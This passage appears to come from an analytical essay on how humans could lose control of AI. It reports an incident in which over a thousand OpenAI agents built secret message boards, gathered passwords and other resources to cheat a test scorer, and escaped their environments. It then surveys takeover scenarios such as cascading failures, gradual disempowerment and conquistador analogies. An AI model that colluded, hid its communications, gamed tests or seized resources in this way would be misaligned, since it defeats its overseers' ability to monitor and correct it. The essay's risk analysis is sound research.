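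The mistake that wasted the most work was the belief about the scorer. Hundreds of agents worked for days on a problem that did not exist, and having so many of them did not correct the error, as we would expect if copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. They had read the same paper and drawn the same conclusion. The belief was also hard to test, because an agent stopped running once it submitted an answer and couldn't tell the others whether it had passed.

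Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One volunteer's experiment, with help from at least six other agents, revealed the beginning of the command that ran the real scorer. But during the period of the investigation, the agents did not find a general way past the scorer they imagined. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

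### How special the case was

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an experimental model that OpenAI had never planned to release. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. The two models worked together without apparent difficulty, but they came from the same developer. Except for their large number, the agents met most of Drexler's conditions for collusion, including similar histories and open communication.

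The agents also had compatible aims. Each had the agent-relative goal of passing its own test, but a single cheat would have worked for all of them. AIs that took over would have to decide what to do with the power afterwards, and these agents never had to settle anything like that. They sought passwords, internet access and other resources to pass a test. The investigators did not report any plan to take power from humans.

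OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official tool. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note on the internal server asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents began to find such notes the next day. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally learned to use improvised channels during training, which then reinforced the behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

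OpenAI had rewarded the July 8 agents for finishing tasks and for working well in teams, so the incident is weaker evidence that any group of AI systems would unite. But OpenAI did not intend to teach them to build secret message boards. The agents carried the habit of cooperating into a setting where nobody wanted it, and other developers have commercial reasons to reward the same behavior.

The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers. In a test after the incident, OpenAI's models were more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they had the instructions and software that come with its products. Even at that lower rate, a company that runs a million agents may see some failures. Cotra thought the impossible tasks mattered more than the test's focus on hacking, since OpenAI had also seen an agent break out of its environment during an impossible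 biology task. Ordinary work also includes many tasks that can't be done as requested.

### How reliable the account is

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. On the first two, they had transcripts covering only about 30% of the relevant activity. Cotra told Patel that the investigators could see agents writing about holds and vetoes, but didn't know whether these had any effect or were "some sort of weird play-acting". They couldn't trace whole projects until the third visit, when they had a dataset covering just over 90% of the activity on the board.

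Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. These copies made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the agents look better coordinated, and their motives more innocent, than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

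OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, though it provided free use of its models and could remove confidential details from the report. The investigators could not question the experimental model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Nobody outside the company can rerun the episode with different tasks or instructions to find out which of its unusual features mattered.

Several people at OpenAI told the investigators that the models involved had been improvising message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of such boards in incidents involving other companies' agents. If those reports are accurate, the cause is probably something common to developers' training methods rather than a peculiarity of one experimental model. Even then, agents from rival companies would not necessarily work together on the same board.

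### What a later group might do

Cotra thinks the agents' motives are much closer to those that could lead to an AI takeover than anything seen six months earlier. Earlier cheating by AI agents usually involved one agent and took minutes or hours. These agents worked on shared projects for days and gathered resources in case they proved useful.

Cotra finds it most reassuring that the agents hardly thought about humans, but suspects this was only because of what they had read. The paper described an automated scorer, so they tried to fool one. If it had described human reviewers, they might have put the same effort into deceiving people, by posting less often or by reading staff messages to see whether anyone had noticed them. This is plausible, since the same models can discuss human feelings and motives in detail, but it remains a guess because nobody can now test the model.

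Cotra's main worry is a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on a company's computers without any human knowing. The July agents had fixed tasks and budgets and could not start new copies of themselves. A group that could do so would no longer depend on volunteers with little time left. It might also recruit each new model the company trained. Cotra thought it quite likely that AI systems would be able to set up such a group within six months unless security improved dramatically.

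One group of agents has already built on another's work on a small scale. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the server. Agents also took over part of OpenAI's research computing that day. According to Cotra, they were so conspicuous that the company quickly shut them down. A group with long-term plans would have needed to be much more discreet.

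Patel saw the silence of the 1,200 agents as a reason to want many independent models, since a model with a different origin might be more likely to report a plot. Cotra doubted that open-source models could do this because they would be much less capable than the systems they were watching. A rival company's best model would be closer in capability, but it would need to read records that developers guard closely. Even in this investigation, OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of its agents' reasoning.

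## How humans could lose control without an AI conspiracy

Humans could lose control even if no AI system made an agreement with another. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that AI systems could take power only by organising themselves, for example through messages like the tens of thousands that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July 2026. But many systems might fail at once because they share a flaw. Competition might gradually move decisions to AI, or rival groups might push a weaker party aside while fighting each other. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list gradual loss of control and an accumulation of AI-caused disruptions separately from takeover by misaligned AI. They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others.

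*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and have no realistic way to regain it. The second condition is much harder to meet, since people have recovered from wars, depressions and dictatorships.

### When many systems fail at once

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a sudden breakdown of this kind in *What failure looks like*. He imagined a world in which companies, police forces and governments already rely heavily on AI. Developers keep the systems that perform well in training. Some of these may seek influence for its own sake, and they will also perform well, because doing their job gains them more influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought they would be hard to remove, since any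 test for good behaviour rewards the systems that are best at appearing to behave well.

An influence-seeking system does best by being useful as long as humans can recover from a failure. That may stop being true once society depends so much on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Each system can recognise this change without communicating with the others. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people would be least able to respond. Such a crisis could serve as a shared signal, like a coup leader's radio broadcast.

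In his account, a few automated systems first respond badly to a local shock and make it worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike those in their training and start to fail too. For example, a storm might close a port, and scheduling software might send every ship to the same alternative port. Trading systems might react to the delays by buying up fuel, leaving power stations without enough. Frightened people would also make mistakes.

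How far a breakdown spreads depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If ten systems fail at first and each failure causes *r* more on average, the total is 10/(1 − *r*) as long as *r* is below 1. That is 20 failures if *r* is 0.5 and 100 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the failures can continue until few working systems are left. Christiano's account suggests that *r* would rise during the crisis, as conditions moved further from those the systems had learned to handle.

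Shared flaws make the initial failure bigger. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI system that has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one company's system fails each day, and its competitors can cover for it. If all the companies use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 lose their systems together about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a company that looks only at its own record can't tell whether the failures are independent or shared.

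Such a failure can also be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that one unusual input can make every copy of a model reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, and a human supervisor would see this as agreement. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents showed this kind of agreement when they shared the false belief about scoring.

Using different models would reduce this danger but wouldn't prevent every cascade. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "flash war" between two countries that have each built a system to detect attacks and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions and launches an attack, and the other retaliates as designed. This can happen even if the systems share no flaw, because each is set up to respond to the other country's attacks.

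Most breakdowns would not meet the second condition for permanent disempowerment. Engineers can restart a power grid, and a system that failed by accident has no reason to stop them. In Christiano's story, the loss becomes permanent because the systems left afterwards try to keep their influence and are too sophisticated for people to remove. One commenter complained that readers took this to mean a takeover without force. The commenter thought any army worth having would be robotic by then, so humans would face military force they could not overcome even if united.

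Christiano also considered a version without any visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces ignored it. They would try to respond, but the response would depend on the same kind of machinery. This version requires automated armies and police, so governments could make it much less likely by keeping people in those jobs.

### When competition moves decisions to AI

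In Critch's best-known story, the "production web", companies become automated without any moment of revolt. At first, software helps managers run their companies. It works so well that it replaces most managers, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction and utilities start to trade mainly with one another, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this group can operate without any outside company. The companies' human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

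People are pleased at first because the companies sell them excellent goods cheaply. But the companies trade too quickly for human banks and switch to digital currencies that regulators can't follow. Board members can no longer tell whether their own companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. It is hard to take the companies to court under competition law because the legal test is whether consumers are worse off, and they plainly aren't. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies keep producing until they have used up farmland, drinking water or oxygen, which humans need but machines don't.

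Critch told the story several times, changing the details but not the ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and the stricter countries give in or decline. Critch compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which will probably get there even if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. Shutting down one bad company would therefore do little good, because another would take its place.

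A critic of the story asked why a company whose AI was faithful to its shareholders would use its resources against them. Such a company could automate completely, trade with the others and still send its profits to human shareholders, who need breathable air. This is a serious gap in the story. Pollution can hurt everyone even if each company serves its owners, but people whose lives were at stake would have a strong reason to regulate it. The story is more convincing if the companies' AI systems are at least slightly misaligned, as Critch assumed when he described their real objectives as opaque products of training.

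*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a broader argument that depends less on misalignment. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. If AI did all this work, institutions would have much less reason to look after people.

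States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what could follow. Because they depend less on taxes from their citizens, they can more easily ignore them and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues think a state that taxed AI companies and had an automated police force could go further by also predicting and stopping protests. They make a similar argument about culture. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology after its followers were gone.

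Disempowerment can be relative, in which people may be rich but have a shrinking say in what happens, or absolute, in which they struggle to get food or land. Relative disempowerment could happen through compound growth. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One lets AI make all its decisions and grows 30% a year, while the other waits for human approval and grows 20%. After 20 years, the slower company is 38 times its original size, but its share of the two companies' combined size has fallen from 50% to 17%.

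This depends on the careful company growing more slowly than its competitor every year. If it spent one year making sure that its AI was trustworthy and then grew at 30% like its competitor, it would keep 43%. People who debated the paper online disagreed about which case is more realistic. The answer may depend on whether developers can check a system once and then trust it to build its successors, or people have to check each new generation.

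### Why owners and voters might not be able to reverse it

The main objection, set out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that people would still own the companies. Wages would disappear, but the income would go to shareholders, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Many people own little or nothing, so this would concentrate wealth among a few humans rather than transfer it to AI. The essay also expresses doubt that the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would compete until they lost everything, especially if honest AI advisers were warning them. Its rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

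*How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They would also have time to use that power, since a gradual problem gives more warning than a coup.

Defenders of the argument reply that property is useful only while somebody enforces the owner's rights. People who lived entirely on dividends and benefits would depend on a state that no longer needed them. A worker whose savings are stolen can earn more, but a pensioner may have nothing to fall back on. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of support "shifting the burden", because it protects people from the economy by making them more vulnerable to the government.

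Owners can also fall behind without losing their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives the example of landed aristocrats, who owned almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution but fell behind because much of the new wealth came from factories instead of land. Shareholders with good AI advisers could move their money faster than an aristocrat could sell an estate, so the example shows that owners could fall behind again, but not that they will.

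People can also keep formal power after losing real power. In the online debate, one person pointed out that Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another replied that kings had not given up power quietly. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and later monarchs gave in partly because they knew what had happened to him. This history shows that formal and real power can separate, but it is poor evidence that this happens without conflict.

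Giving every citizen a loyal AI representative would help somewhat. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that companies and governments would have representatives too, and could afford better ones. A company's AI systems would also find it easier to act together than those of a million citizens, because they would share a single aim. On this view, people also need a state whose purpose is to keep them in charge.

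Early on, a government could slow automation without much trouble, but voters may not want it to, because people would be getting richer and the harm would be hard to prove. Later, the harm might be obvious, but in one version of Critch's story a shutdown would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depended on them. People might also forget how to do without AI. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* summarises a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, in which delegating more work to AI erodes the abilities people would need to resist it.

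Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such stories leave out politics. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but hardly any feedback, such as strikes, protest movements and new parties, that would slow it. Jedlička expects that the prospect of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives, and that the trend could then split, reverse or jump. This is a good reason to doubt that humans would slide smoothly into irrelevance. It is less clear that the opposition would win, because a country that slowed down would lose ground in the same competition between countries.

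The argument therefore better explains how most people could lose influence than how everyone could. Some humans might remain in control, but the rest would still have lost their influence.

### How rivals conquered while fighting each other

The European conquests of the sixteenth century suggest that AI systems could displace humans without first uniting. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three conquerors who kept fighting their own side. Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico illegally in 1519 with about 500 men. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice that size to arrest him, he defeated it and added the survivors to his army. Francisco Pizarro attacked the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and the Spaniards fought a civil war among themselves before they had finished conquering it. Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports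 around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, including Malacca, which he took against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

Local allies did much of the fighting for Cortés. In the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of these warriors came from Tlaxcala, a city that resented Aztec power. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled over them too. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, also treats defection as central to the empire's fall, and warns that the Spanish wrote their accounts to present the conquest as a just war.

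Kokotajlo thought better weapons only partly explained the European conquests. He doubted that 500 local warriors could have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and gone home. He guessed that the Europeans were better at diplomacy and strategy because they had more experience of this kind of conquest. They knew when they could break a promise, while the Inca emperor let Pizarro approach and became his hostage. If that is right, an AI could win with only a moderate advantage in dealing with people, even without miraculous weapons.

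A commenter objected that disease mattered far more, citing the historian Alfred Crosby and the writers Charles Mann and Jared Diamond. Smallpox had killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. The disease had killed 60–90% of the Inca population within a few years. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and people there had immunity to these diseases.

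Kokotajlo first conceded that such conquests might require a period of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed. His best evidence is Afonso, who won without an epidemic against enemies who sometimes had more cannons. But Afonso took ports rather than empires, so his success is less relevant to world takeover. In Mexico, smallpox spread only after Cortés had been there for more than a year, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. The epidemic may explain why the Aztecs collapsed and why nobody could later drive the Spaniards out, but not why so many local people fought on the Spanish side.

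The conquerors also differed from AI systems. People build AI systems and can retrain them or cut off their electricity, but the Aztecs had no such control over the Spaniards. The Spaniards shared a language, a religion and a king, and Kokotajlo himself presumed that they were united in the ways that mattered. The conquerors' governments were less divided than their captains, since Spain and Portugal had agreed in 1494 to split the lands beyond Europe between them. Modern governments can also read about Tlaxcala, but knowing the history may not help a government that is losing a war when a rival's AI offers it support.

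### What changes when there are many systems

In an online debate about whether *What failure looks like* describes an existential risk, one participant argued that AI systems would have interests as varied as people's. If an AI or AI-led group tried to seize power, all the human-led groups and many of the other AI-led ones would probably resist, because they would prefer the existing order to the challenger's plans. The participant still thought a takeover was possible if the AI-led groups became far more powerful than the human-led ones.

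This reply is strongest against a single system that openly tries to take over, and having many independent systems does make that less likely. The reply is weaker when defenders fail along with everyone else. Many systems protect against shared flaws only if they are different models that don't make the same mistakes. More systems also mean more connections through which a failure can spread.

Gradual disempowerment involves no single bid for power that people could resist, and it is probably more likely in a world with many competitors. Critch expected runaway production to be more probable with several powers than with one, because competition favours whichever companies and AI systems produce fastest. A single dominant power could stop the race, but people would then have to trust it. One commenter on Critch's story thought slow progress would remove most of the danger from a single rogue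 AI but much less of the danger from competition.

Conquest by rivals also requires several powers, so it becomes more likely when no single power is dominant. But divided AI systems would give humans a chance to find allies, as the Tlaxcalans did. They chose the winning side and still lost their independence, because they could not hold Spain to its promises once the Aztecs were gone.
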